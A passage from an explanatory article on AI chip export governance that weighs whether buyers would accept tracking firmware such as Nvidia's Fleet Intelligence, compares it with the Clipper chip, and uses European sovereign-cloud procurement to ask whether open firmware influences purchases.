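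The two sides disagree most sharply about sales. Clipper attracted hardly any buyers, and Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their AI chips as free of tracking. The Action Fund expects the opposite, because the United States could safely export more chips if it could verify where they went. Rudometkin's willingness to install Fleet Intelligence supports the Action Fund's view for now. But Clipper had to compete with encryption software that cost almost nothing, and Nvidia's customers have no such alternative. Transformer described Huawei's chips as far behind American ones in quality and scale in 2025. If that gap closes, buyers who accepted tracking because they had no choice could leave Nvidia.

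### Whether openness has changed a purchase

There seems to be no published survey or buying decision in which a government or data centre chose an AI accelerator because its firmware was open. In the study where greater transparency made people more comfortable sharing data, the participants were individuals asked about their own information, not officials asked about buying chips. Microsoft has let governments, including China's and Russia's, examine Windows source code since 2003, and both countries went on using Windows widely. They might well have done so without seeing the code, because so much of their other software needed Windows.

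European purchases of cloud services offer some indirect evidence. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, for cloud services under European control. TecnoAndroid's *Cloud sovrano europeo* says public buyers increasingly ask who runs the infrastructure, who holds the encryption keys and how easily they could change supplier. Nextcloud, which makes open-source office software that customers can host themselves, claims that demand has grown about fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began. But T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's computing division, reports more than fourfold growth in demand for its own European-controlled services since mid-2025. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting high demand, but the similarity of their figures suggests that buyers may care more about a supplier's nationality than about its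 source code.

Interest does not always lead to a sale either. IONOS, a German cloud company, estimates that fewer than one in ten of its negotiations with public bodies result in a contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still have more than 70 percent of the European market.

Flynn also says that some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives. This is probably the best sign that openness can influence a government's choice, but open-source software gives the buyer more than the right to read the code. A ministry that runs Nextcloud can change the program, hire another company to maintain it and keep using it if the supplier comes under foreign pressure. The data centre in Kuala Lumpur could do none of this with governance firmware that only the vendor could sign, even if it could read the code.
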